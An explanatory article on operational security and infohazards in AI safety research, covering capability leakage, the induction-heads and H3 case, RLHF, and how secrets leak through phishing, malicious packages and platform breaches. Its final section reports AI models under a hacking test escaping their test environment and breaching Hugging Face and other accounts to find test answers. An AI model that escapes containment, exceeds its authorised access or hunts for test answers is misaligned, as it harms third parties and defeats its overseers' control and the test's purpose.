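# Operational security in AI safety research organisations

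## What operational security means for an AI safety group

Operational security, or opsec, is the practice of finding out which facts about one's work would help an adversary or competitor, how they could learn those facts, and which habits and controls would prevent it. It began in the US military, and some AI safety groups have adopted it because research meant to make AI safer can also show others how to build more capable AI, and they fear that faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, decided in 2018 to keep its results internal unless someone chose to release them. The start-up Conjecture wrote rules for the same problem in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). Other researchers think the harm such secrecy does to safety work outweighs the protection it provides.

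Suppose three people at a safety group work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. They have saved copies of a small language model at many points in its training to find out when a certain mechanism forms. They notice that one set of parameters barely changes for the first third of the run, which delays the learning that follows. Out of curiosity, they start those parameters at different values and find that the model reaches the same accuracy with 30% less computing.

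The case is invented, but Conjecture planned for a very similar one. The company was certain that some of its staff would find ways to make AI more capable while studying how to make it safe. One of the scenarios it wrote for them describes an employee on a public project who suspects that the next experiments may reveal such a method. Our three researchers now have to decide whom to tell. A colleague at the next desk could probably explain the effect within hours. The company that lends them computing time would like to know about anything that reduces the amount needed. A workshop deadline is three weeks away, and the finding would make the paper much better.

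### What leaks, and who loses by it

Capability leakage is the spread of information from a safety group that lets others build more capable AI sooner. For example, a group might find a change that makes training more efficient. If people who train large models learn of the change, and it still works at that size, they can get the same capability for less money or more capability for the same money. Somebody else would probably have found it eventually, so the damage is that developers get it months earlier. Anyone who thinks that earlier progress does no harm will see no reason to prevent such leaks.

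The general term for dangerous knowledge, "information hazard", comes from philosophy. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. People now shorten this to "infohazard" and use the word for the information itself. Conjecture narrowed the term in its policy to information that speeds up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

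The company also noted that some people use the word for information that hurts whoever hears it, and others for information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used "exfohazard" for information that is harmless to the person who learns it but harmful if it spreads. *Can Knowledge Hurt You* equates exfohazards with what Anders Sandberg called external information hazards, and counts military plans and corporate trade secrets among them. The training trick is an exfohazard because it doesn't harm the three researchers who know it but could do harm if it spread.

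Capability leakage differs from the leak of a pathogen's genetic sequence, one of Bostrom's own examples, in what the recipient wants. The sequence is dangerous because somebody may use it to kill people. The engineer who reads about the training trick wants a cheaper training run and means no harm, so vetting readers for bad intentions would not help much. Capability leakage also differs from the disclosure of a software flaw, because there is no fix to wait for before publishing a faster way to train models. Nonlinear, an incubator that published its reading notes on infohazards, quotes the computer security norm of not publicising a vulnerability before there is a fix. Publication does little damage once users have installed the fix.

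When an ordinary trade secret leaks, the owner loses its competitive advantage to another firm, a risk Bostrom calls an intellectual property hazard. The firm means to use its secret, whereas a safety group may prefer that nobody use a dangerous technique, itself included. If the group is right about the danger, a leak harms everybody. A commercial laboratory can have both reasons for keeping the same technique secret, and outsiders cannot tell from its silence which one applies. That leaves room for abuse, since "infohazard" sounds like a nobler reason for secrecy than "embarrassing" or "profitable". Conjecture addresses part of this problem, at least on paper, by stating that its policy covers direct hazards related to AGI capabilities and does not extend to public relations or reputation.

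### Opsec by the official definition

The glossary entry *operations security (OPSEC)*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines opsec as a process that keeps possible opponents from learning what an organisation can do and what it plans to do. The organisation finds the "generally unclassified evidence" that its sensitive work leaves behind, and then guards it. Classified papers are already physically secured, so opsec deals with the related material that people haven't thought to protect.

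The method dates from September 1966. According to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Purple Dragon Study*, the National Security Agency and other US organisations investigated the poor results of bombing raids in Vietnam and found that weak operational security had been giving the enemy advance warning. Traditional security programmes were already in place. Interagency OPSEC Support Staff's *The National OPSEC Program* (1990), a monograph from the office that trained other agencies, explains that the investigators examined American operations from the enemy's side and asked how the enemy could have known. It compares the method to a householder arranging for a neighbour to collect the newspapers during a holiday.

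A presidential directive of 1988 made operational security a national programme. The White House's fact sheet on the directive, *National Operations Security Program*, gives five steps: identify critical information, analyse threats, analyse vulnerabilities, assess risks and apply countermeasures. Some later accounts, such as The Cipher Brief's *Loose Lips Can Still Sink Ships*, count six. The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff thought the method was as suitable for research and development as for combat. They wanted the people who run an activity, which in a safety group means the researchers, to carry it out with specialists as advisers.

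Identifying critical information means picking out the few facts whose disclosure would defeat the purpose of the work. The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff call these "core secrets". For the interpretability team, the most obvious is the change to the starting values. The size of the saving also belongs on the list, because others who learned it was 30% would know that the search was worthwhile. So does the observation about the sluggish parameters, because a good engineer could work out the rest from it. The team may be reluctant to withhold this observation, since it is also their scientific result. Most of what they know about the model (which mechanism forms when, how they measured it) can stay off the list.

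The team needs a threat model, a statement of who might want the information, what they can do and how they would try to get it. Under the official guidance, the team should expect more than one adversary, each after something different. Here they might include engineers at large AI companies, start-ups short of computing power, hobbyists with a few graphics cards, and a state intelligence service. "Adversary" is an odd word for most of them, because they are strangers or friends who would learn the trick by reading the team's paper or asking about it in conversation, and then use it.

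To find its vulnerabilities, a group reviews its work chronologically, as an outsider would see it, and looks for what the Interagency OPSEC Support Staff call indicators, which are activities and scraps of data that are harmless on their own but that someone can piece together. The most accessible ones come from support work such as administration, budgeting and communications. The interpretability team might find a public code repository with the commit message "new init, much faster", a results page open to anyone with the link, and a draft talk title containing the word "efficient". It might also find that a member has asked about starting values on a public forum, and that somebody in accounts has noticed the team's computing bill drop by almost a third. A project that used to post weekly updates might have stopped, which is itself an indicator.

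Risk assessment matches vulnerabilities to threats. Serious vulnerabilities that a clearly present adversary could exploit take priority over minor ones where the adversary can collect little. The manager then weighs the harm a leak would do, and how likely it is, against the cost of preventing it. A countermeasure is worth having if (p₀ − p₁) × L > C, where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of a leak without it and with it, L is the harm a leak would do, and C is the cost of the countermeasure.

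As a hypothetical example, if moving the code to a private repository takes one afternoon and cuts the chance of a leak from 20% to 5%, it is worthwhile when a leak would be worse than losing about seven afternoons of work. Few people would dispute that it would be. Withholding the paper might cut the chance from near certainty to 20%, but the group loses a paper, so it is worthwhile only if a leak would be worse than losing 1.25 papers. This decision is harder because it depends on how much harm a leak would do, which nobody has measured.

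Nonlinear's notes offer two tests that help a little. The first is potency, the size of the effect the information could have. If potency is low, the group can stop worrying. Otherwise, it should ask about counterfactual rarity, which is how few other people have the information or soon will. Holding back a rare and potent fact may achieve something. For a potent fact that is already common, the notes recommend controlling what people do with it. They also warn against assuming that something is widely known just because one knows it oneself. Our team would have to guess whether the large companies already initialise their parameters this way, because those companies do not publish everything they do.

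People new to AI safety may misjudge which research is hazardous. In *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, one newcomer argued for caution, but later added a note withdrawing part of the endorsement. They had been too new to the field to judge how hazardous a given piece of research was, and now believed that their determination never to advance capabilities, even indirectly, had held back their own progress. Conjecture is more cautious, arguing that since it is usually unclear beforehand which leaks would be bad, staff should treat a doubtful idea as hazardous until they have checked with the project's leader.

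Finally, countermeasures can be anything likely to work in the situation. The team can close the results page, rename the talk and agree on who knows. Nonlinear's notes also list several options between full publication and silence, including sharing only some of the information, sharing it with only some people, and watching whether others are about to find the same thing. The paper might describe the mechanism and leave out the training curves, though this protects little if the sluggish parameters reveal the trick.

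Government guidance also lists deception, which would be a poor fit for a small field where people rely on one another's word. Conjecture tells staff to admit, if asked directly, that they follow a secrecy policy. When no measure is practical, the official advice is to accept the damage or cancel the operation. The process then repeats, because the facts change. If a company later publishes the same technique, the team can drop the secret and the measures that protect it.

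### Four practices that people run together

Information security protects data, accounts and machines against unauthorised reading, alteration or loss, through measures such as disk encryption and login keys. Even if a team does all of this perfectly, a member can still reveal a secret by explaining it to a friend at a conference. An infohazard policy would cover that conversation, because it sets out which information the group considers dangerous and who may hear it. A publication policy determines what the group releases on purpose, such as papers, code, models and blog posts. Operational security is the analysis that should inform all of these, and it also identifies sources of leaks that may fall under none of them, such as the computing bill.

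A group can have one of these and lack the others. Conjecture said that its 2022 policy was designed to avoid leaks, particularly accidental ones, "rather than being spy-resistant", and that later policies would deal with information security and opsec. By the official definition, a good part of the 2022 policy is already opsec. For instance, it asks staff not to let outsiders learn that the company is interested in a technique from the published literature, which the Purple Dragon investigators would have recognised as control of an indicator. Conjecture seems to have used "opsec" more narrowly, to mean defence against people who are actively trying to find out its secrets.

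In a comment under *publishing alignment research and exfohazards*, one reader thought this kind of aim was too low. The reader argued that anyone who takes infohazards seriously has to plan for the intelligence services of rival superpowers, and doubted that a safety group could keep out a determined government. If it couldn't, the group would be sharing its secrets only with the most capable and dangerous organisations there are. This seems right as a warning against false confidence, but it is a weaker argument against modest precautions. A government has to know that there is something worth taking, and three people with a small model give it little reason to look. Their trick is far more likely to spread through a preprint or a chat, where modest precautions do some good.

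### What a group may have to protect

What a safety group holds comes partly as files and partly as ideas.

| What the group holds | Form | What someone else would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model | File | The model itself |
| Training code | File | A working recipe, with the details that papers leave out |
| Algorithmic insights: ideas about architecture, data or training that give more capability for the same computing power | Idea | A cheaper route to the same capability |
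| Unpublished evaluation results | File for the scores, idea for the headline | Knowledge of what a model can do |
| Other organisations' secrets, such as details of an unreleased model | Either | Whatever the other organisation was protecting |
| The fact of being interested in a technique | Idea | A hint about where to look |

Ideas are harder to secure than files. A file's owner can count the copies, limit who opens it and log who did. An idea may be short enough to pass on in a sentence, everyone who hears it can repeat it, and an outsider may soon think of it independently. Conjecture found ideas very hard to keep track of, so it tries to confine them to specific repositories and projects. The interpretability team has its trick both as code and as an idea. It can move the few lines of code to a private repository in a minute, but three people already know how the trick works. A team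 that studies an openly available model has no weights of its own to guard, and its secrets are mostly ideas.

Bostrom drew much the same line between data hazards, such as a bomb's blueprint, and idea hazards, where a general idea does harm even without a detailed specification. He observed that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to succeed at it. Evaluation results therefore carry both hazards, since the detailed data may be locked away while news that a model succeeded still leaks quite easily. Other organisations' secrets are a further difficulty because the group holding them did not make the threat model and has no right to decide that the risk is small. The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff noted in 1990 that critical information is sometimes another organisation's core secrets.

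Conjecture counts the last row as a presumptive infohazard, even though anyone can read about the technique. Its five kinds of presumptive infohazard are code that trains networks faster, new techniques, new theories, the use of a published technique, and interest in using one. The last is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Someone with a thousand published ideas to choose from faces a long search, and a hint about which of them a competent group takes seriously shortens it.

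Trying to conceal something can give the same hint. Bostrom recalls *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. How informative the hint is depends on its source. A university group that few people follow could probably mention its interests freely, but a group known for backing techniques that later worked might reveal something through a job advertisement.

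## How safety and interpretability research can make AI more capable

A safety finding speeds up AI development only if it suggests a change to a model's architecture, data or training, and someone with the staff and hardware to use that change learns of it. The change must also work in large models and arrive earlier than it otherwise would have. A finding may fail to meet these conditions even if it alarmed the researchers who made it.

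The interpretability team with the 30% saving already has a finding and a change based on it. The team doesn't know whether the change works at scale, because many changes that help a small model do nothing for one ten thousand times larger, and it can't afford the test. It also doesn't know whether the large companies already use the change.

The expected speed-up from a finding is P(change) × P(reach) × P(scale) × T. P(change) is the probability that the finding suggests a useful change, P(reach) that the change reaches a capable developer, and P(scale) that it works at scale, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. T is how much earlier the developer gets the improvement. If a team publishes the finding and guesses 1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the probabilities and three months for T, the expected speed-up is 0.24 months, or about a week. Secrecy changes only P(reach). Cutting it from 0.8 to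 0.2 would reduce the expected speed-up by five or six days, but this delays only one improvement, which matters much less than delaying AGI by the same amount. These numbers are invented, and a team that put P(scale) at 0.9 would expect a speed-up nine times as large.

### Induction heads and the H3 paper

The best-documented interpretability case began with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic on how language models use earlier text. It studied transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Some heads, called induction heads, learn to continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", an induction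 head makes "sat" more likely.

This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the token after it, so "sat" now carries information about "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head uses that information to attend to "sat" and raises its probability. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer isn't enough because "sat" and the later "cat" initially have no information in common. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

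Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and removed individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed abruptly early in training, just as the models became much better at using context. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads greatly reduced that ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. Three years later, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) was still comparing induction heads with a rival explanation, and the research had not made any model more capable.

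The change came from a university group working on a different problem. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, wanted to know why state space models were worse at language than transformers. Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it at every token:

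xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ, yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here u is the input, x the summary, y the output, and A, B, C and D are learned matrices. Computation grows almost in proportion to sequence length, but the summary may have lost a detail needed later.

To find the weakness, Fu and colleagues used two miniature tasks that Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning. In the induction-head task, a model sees 30 tokens and must recall which one followed a special marker. In associative recall it sees several pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", and must give the partner of one of the letters. They tested small models with two layers:

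| Type of layer | Induction-head task, % correct | Associative recall, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Gated State Spaces and S4D were existing state space designs. Fu and colleagues concluded from their failures that these designs could not reliably remember what followed a particular event or compare tokens across a sequence. They built the H3 layer to do both:

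output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three different projections of the input, and ⊙ means multiplying element by element. The shift part holds the last few tokens, and the diagonal part can store information for the whole sequence. Suppose the layer has to store the pair "a" and 3. When 3 arrives, the shift part still holds "a", so the inner multiplication passes 3 to the diagonal part. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication outputs 3.

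Fu and colleagues measured perplexity on ordinary web text. Lower perplexity means a model predicts the next token better. Among models with about 125 million parameters, a transformer scored 20.6, H3 scored 21.0, and the two older designs scored 24.0 and 24.9. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest scored 19.6, better than the transformer. The hybrid still had lower perplexity than a transformer when both had 2.7 billion parameters. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

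The safety work almost certainly influenced this. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Mckernon and Shovelain quote a report that two capability papers named the induction-heads research as a core motivation, and that their authors confirmed it. How much it influenced the H3 paper is less clear. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to a 2016 paper, so one of the two tests was available years before Anthropic's work. They took the general form of the layer from linear attention, an older method for reducing the computation attention requires. They also report that Gated State Spaces, with the same two attention layers added, scored 19.8. A hybrid without H3 therefore achieved 0.8 of the H3 hybrid's 1.0-point improvement over the transformer. The speed came from the recurrent design and new code for graphics processors, neither of which needed induction heads.

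### What became of the architecture

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post that brought H3 to the attention of safety researchers, said that the H3 paper and a follow-up called Hyena would probably not shorten timelines much, because this type of architecture seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. The post nevertheless described H3 as a reason to take the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously, because it was a real example of understanding that led to a capability improvement. One commenter replied that earlier capability papers had also credited interpretability, and that as far as they knew none of the resulting advances had lasted as models grew. The commenter cautioned that this was not very reassuring, because so few advances of any kind last that each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could matter a great deal.

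By 2026 the forecast had turned out half right. Other designs had replaced H3, but some of the largest open models now use related layers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mostly from mixture-of-experts layers and Mamba-2 layers, a later kind of state space layer, with only a few attention layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), which examined hybrids of up to 397 billion parameters, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, for every layer of full attention. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi brand, built its 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 on a related layer, Kimi Delta Attention (Kimi, 2026). Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* counts 69 such layers out of 93, all of which Moonshot kept in November's K3.1 Pro.

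Kimi reports that K3 uses computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. That gain comes from the new attention mechanism and from changes to the expert layers, the data and the training recipe, so nobody outside Kimi can tell how much the attention mechanism contributed. Kimi also says that K3 trails the best proprietary models, whose architectures are mostly secret.

K3's layers can be traced loosely back to induction heads. *Mamba* (2023) compares its design with H3 and uses the induction-head task as a test. The title of Gated DeltaNet's paper presents it as an improvement on Mamba-2, and *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Delta Attention refines Gated DeltaNet by letting different parts of the memory fade at different rates. But each step added something new. *Mamba* reports results on a test where a model must copy certain tokens and ignore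 the rest. The H3 design scored 57.0% with an older state space layer and 99.7% with Mamba's selective layer, while the full Mamba design scored 99.8%. Almost all of that gain came from selectivity, which H3 did not have.

The most durable contribution may be the induction-head task, used as a test. The Mamba researchers trained a small model on the task with sequences of 256 tokens and found that it still worked on sequences of over a million. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) includes an induction-head probe among its three synthetic tests. Tests like these take little compute and help designers discard bad ideas before an expensive training run, a benefit that would be hard to see in a list of breakthroughs.

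The architecture has also failed at scale. MiniMax (2025), another Chinese developer, found that its small hybrids of linear and full attention matched full attention on the leaderboards, but larger ones had clear deficits in multi-step reasoning. The company therefore used full attention throughout its M2 model. For the successor, M3, it turned to sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. Since some developers have made this family of architectures work at scale, the weak point in the H3 case is now timing. Nobody has shown that the hybrids of 2025 and 2026 would have come later if Anthropic had not published its work on induction heads. Given the older recall test and the rival hybrid at 19.8, I'd guess any delay would have been small.

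### Human feedback and the chatbot boom

The most debated case in alignment research is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) as a way to train a system towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward in training. With about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

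Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the feedback stage took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI then used RLHF in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

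Here the finding clearly led to a change that a capable developer adopted and that worked at scale. The dispute is about timing. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that RLHF had so far made little difference to the commercial value of models. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have adopted such a simple idea as RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also saw RLHF as a necessary first step towards better alignment methods.

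Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. On this view, the method did damage by making existing models pleasant enough for the public to use, which brought in money and attention.

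The two positions differ on how much of ChatGPT's success depended on RLHF, and on how soon someone else would have released a chatbot that people liked. Ouyang and colleagues found that, at the same size, models trained only to imitate example answers did better than GPT-3 but worse than the RLHF models, which partly supports each side. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if the public would have been nearly as impressed by the imitation-only models, which is plausible but can no longer be tested. Even so, RLHF is a much stronger example of a capabilities externality than H3, because a leading company used the safety researchers' own method in the product that set off the boom.

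### Does understanding help both sides equally?

Some safety researchers think interpretability research will unavoidably make AI more capable, because the better people understand a network, the better they can both align it and improve it, in roughly equal proportion. Someone who understood a Go-playing network well enough to write out its method by hand would probably also see how to make it play better. On this view, weak interpretability tools are safe because they reveal little, but for the same reason they do little for alignment. Nate Soares of MIRI has concluded that interpretability research should become more closed as it succeeds.

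Mckernon and Shovelain make a similar argument and offer DeepMind's Chinchilla study as an example. The study found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, and DeepMind used the result to train a model that beat larger competitors. It is a poor example of an externality because its aim was to get more performance from a given amount of computing power. It shows that understanding can improve models, which few people deny, but gives little evidence about work with a different aim.

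Even if the proportionality claim is true, publication could still be good for safety, because the safety field is so much smaller. If safety research makes 10 units of progress a year and capabilities research makes 1,000, a finding worth one unit to each brings safety forward by about five weeks and capabilities by about nine hours. But the larger field may get more out of the same finding, since thousands of engineers can try it in different products. If the finding were worth 100 units to capabilities research, both fields would gain about five weeks. The argument therefore depends on how much more a finding is worth to capabilities research than to safety research, which nobody has measured.

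The commenters on the H3 case study split along similar lines. One thought interpretability did net harm, because alignment is harder than capabilities work and has fewer people, so developers will usually find a use for a discovery before alignment researchers do. Another pointed out that this doesn't follow, because one more way to improve a model hardly helps when there are already many easy ones, whereas a workable approach to a problem with no known solution could help enormously. For example, a company with twenty promising efficiency ideas and only enough computing power to test five would gain little from a twenty-first.

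The first commenter wanted interpretability researchers to choose narrower targets, such as how models represent values, so that any use of the results would probably be for alignment. Mckernon and Shovelain likewise consider it safer to work out an AI's values than its plans, because developers could use knowledge of its plans to improve its planning. The other commenter objected that a narrow project helps with the problem it targets, but broad exploration is more likely to turn up problems nobody knew to look for.

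### Measuring the side effects

Sceptics of the proportionality argument ask for examples. They think interpretability has produced almost no capability gains at the frontier, and that researchers could test this empirically. Anyone who proposes a safety method should report its effect on general capability tests as well as on safety. A method that makes hidden backdoors in a model easier to detect but leaves the model's general accuracy unchanged, for example, has improved safety without improving capability.

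*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely scores on safety benchmarks track general capability. The researchers collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard capability benchmarks, used principal component analysis to reduce each model's results to a single capability score, and correlated that score with the models' results on each safety benchmark. Results on some supposed safety tests, including a popular one for truthfulness, rose closely with capability. Results on tests of social bias did so much less. More capable models did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where knowing more counts as less safe. The researchers used "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress, and recommended safety tests that do not simply track capability.

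To find out whether a method designed to raise a model's score on a test also makes the model more capable, someone has to apply the method and measure the same model before and after. A correlation across models shows only that bigger and better-trained models score higher on the test. Chen, Arditi and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison in *Persona Vectors* (2025), which used interpretability during training. They found directions in a model's internal activity that corresponded to traits such as flattery and making up facts. By adding such a direction during further training, they reduced how far the training data pushed the model towards the trait, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed little.

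However, before-and-after scores would not have flagged the work that led to H3. Olsson and colleagues did not offer a better model, so a capability test would have found no change, and the gain appeared months later in another group's architecture. Benchmarks can also give false reassurance about the models they do cover, as MiniMax found when its small hybrids matched full attention and its larger ones did not. Reporting capability scores takes little effort and exposes methods that are capability research under another name, but the scores cannot predict what a reader will do with an idea.

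### Does interpretability improve training now?

Evidence is growing that interpretability research sometimes improves models. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists cases where he thinks it has. Research on induction heads led to better state space models, including H3, and the discovery of register tokens improved transformers for images. Studies of how transformers handle token position helped make today's long contexts possible. Potts counts a good deal of informal analysis as interpretability. If only reverse-engineering circuits counts, there are fewer examples, with H3 among the main ones.

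Potts is less satisfied with what the field has done for safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's instructions. As far as the public knows, analysing the model's internals did not help anyone foresee the problem or fix it. Potts wrote that he still had no success story, though *Persona Vectors*, from the same summer, showed a possible way to use interpretability against flattery. If his account is right, interpretability has so far done more to improve models than to make them safe, which is the imbalance that worried the pessimists who commented on the H3 post.

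MiniMax's experience suggests how close the safety and capability uses of interpretability can be. The company tried to convert a partly trained model to a design that needs less compute because some of its attention covers only a window of recent tokens. The converted model got noticeably worse as texts grew longer. MiniMax found that induction heads and similar patterns had formed early in training, and that further training could hardly change them. Engineers could have kept full attention for those heads alone, but MiniMax judged it nearly impossible to find them all. A tool that found every one would be an advance in interpretability, and it might also have let MiniMax use the more efficient design.

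## How information leaves a research group

Even if the interpretability team with the 30% saving decided today not to publish its trick, a large AI company might still learn of it within a year. Most of the ways the trick could get out don't involve theft. All three members can explain it from memory, the code is on their laptops and on a hosting service, and an early draft of the paper describes the sluggish parameters.

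### What researchers give away themselves

Papers and posts carry the most information to the most people. A paper sets out the finding and the method, often with code, for anyone to read, including engineers at the largest companies. Publication is at least deliberate, unlike a hack, though some people conclude from its reach that hacking hardly matters. Authors may still release more than they meant to. Our team could leave the trick out of its text but release a configuration file containing the new starting values. Forum posts feel more like talk among colleagues, but the same engineers can read them. Conjecture counts LessWrong and similar forums as public, along with the open chat channels of EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models. It tells staff to assume that anything they post there is permanently public.

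People reveal less in conversation, sometimes only a hint, but the listener often knows the field well enough to use it. Conjecture's scenarios for staff include a researcher at a conference asking what everybody at the company is working on, and somebody at a coffee meeting describing an idea close to a secret project. The employee at the coffee meeting is tempted to talk because there may never be another chance. Even an employee's sudden interest in a stranger's remark about starting values could be a hint.

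Friends and partners usually can't use a training trick, but they may repeat it to someone who can. Conjecture advises staff against bragging, "especially to romantic interests". Employees may have good reason to trust their own partners, but if everyone in a company of 30 confides in theirs, each employee depends on the discretion of 29 colleagues' partners, whom they did not choose and may never have met.

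People who change jobs take everything they remember with them, including failed experiments, which papers rarely report and which could save a competitor months. The new employer may well be a company that trains large models, where the knowledge is worth the most. People can also reveal information without meaning to. After a year studying how small models learn, they will have hunches about what to try first and may not be able to tell which ones came from a secret project. Conjecture accounts for this within the company by keeping people who have left a project on the list of those who know its secret.

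Documents can reveal what their authors thought they had removed. Google Docs keeps a file's editing history, so a collaborator at another organisation may be able to read a paragraph that the team deleted before sharing the file. Code repositories also keep old versions, so new starting values deleted from the latest version remain in earlier ones. If a link works for anyone, a reviewer can pass it on to colleagues. Conjecture warns that writing leaves more traces than speech, often because software records it without the writer's knowledge. It considers its own lists of who knows each secret a minor hazard, presumably because a thief could use one to choose a target.

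### What outsiders take

Phishing means tricking someone into opening a harmful file or handing over a password. The attacker can then open whatever the victim's account can, such as email, drafts and shared folders. In a team of three where everybody can open everything, one account may be enough to expose all of the team's work.

In May 2024, someone sent a small group of American AI experts AI-themed emails carrying SugarGh0st, malware that gives its operator remote control of a computer. The security company Proofpoint, which spotted the campaign, reported in *Artificial Sweetener* that there were fewer than ten targets and that all of them seemed to have a direct connection to one leading US AI organisation. Proofpoint thought the senders were probably after non-public information about generative AI, but did not report that they had obtained anything. It found signs that they worked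 in Chinese, but could not confidently tie the campaign to any state's objectives. It also published technical details to help other organisations recognise the malware.

The campaign is a warning to individual researchers because the senders chose their targets narrowly. Almost all the addresses used in this and earlier SugarGh0st campaigns appeared to be public. Academics can hardly avoid making their addresses public, since they print them on their papers.

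Compromised software packages are a risk because researchers constantly run code written by strangers. A malicious package can copy passwords and access keys from a computer and send them to whoever planted it, who can then open the owner's files elsewhere. In a similar attack in May 2026, somebody uploaded a fake OpenAI tool to Hugging Face, a service where researchers share models and datasets. The tool claimed to remove private information from training data, which would have appealed to careful researchers in particular, and it stole credentials from people who ran it. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company HiddenLayer of about 244,000 downloads in roughly 36 hours. The number of victims may be much lower, because download counts can include repeat and automated downloads. After the fake came down, people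 who had run it still needed to replace every password and key that the computer could reach.

A break-in at a shared platform can expose files from many groups at once, however careful each has been. LessWrong, where safety researchers publish much of their informal work, warned its users of this risk in April 2026. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found large numbers of unknown software flaws. The small team that runs the forum said it often puts speed ahead of security and treats some data as private only in a social sense. It asked users not to keep highly sensitive information in drafts or private messages.

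A draft may contain a result that a group is still deciding whether to release. The team expected anyone who stole the forum's data to search it automatically for passwords, cryptocurrency keys and keys to AI services. Such a search would miss a training trick described in plain English. However, language models have made it cheap to read huge amounts of text, so a thief could also look for research ideas.

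The forum's team planned no immediate changes and said permanently deleting users' data would require many months of engineering work. One user proposed erasing private messages after a year of inactivity and emailing people a copy beforehand. A member of the team replied that this would still be too annoying, and put the chance of an attacker publishing everyone's messages below 5%. That trade-off may be sensible for a discussion forum, but a careless message from years ago could still expose a research group's secret.

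In July 2026, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a platform that many groups use for unpublished work. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities. The models escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, looking for answers to the test (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, and later added that they had also broken into four accounts on four other services.

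Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It later found that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The intruder had also read some records of search queries. Hugging Face fixed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and improved its alarms. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which let software into an account without a password, and to check their accounts for unusual activity.

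These findings are somewhat reassuring for most groups with private models on the site. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the logs examined does not prove that nothing left the system. Losing test material can also matter to a safety group, because researchers learn little from testing a model that has seen the answers.

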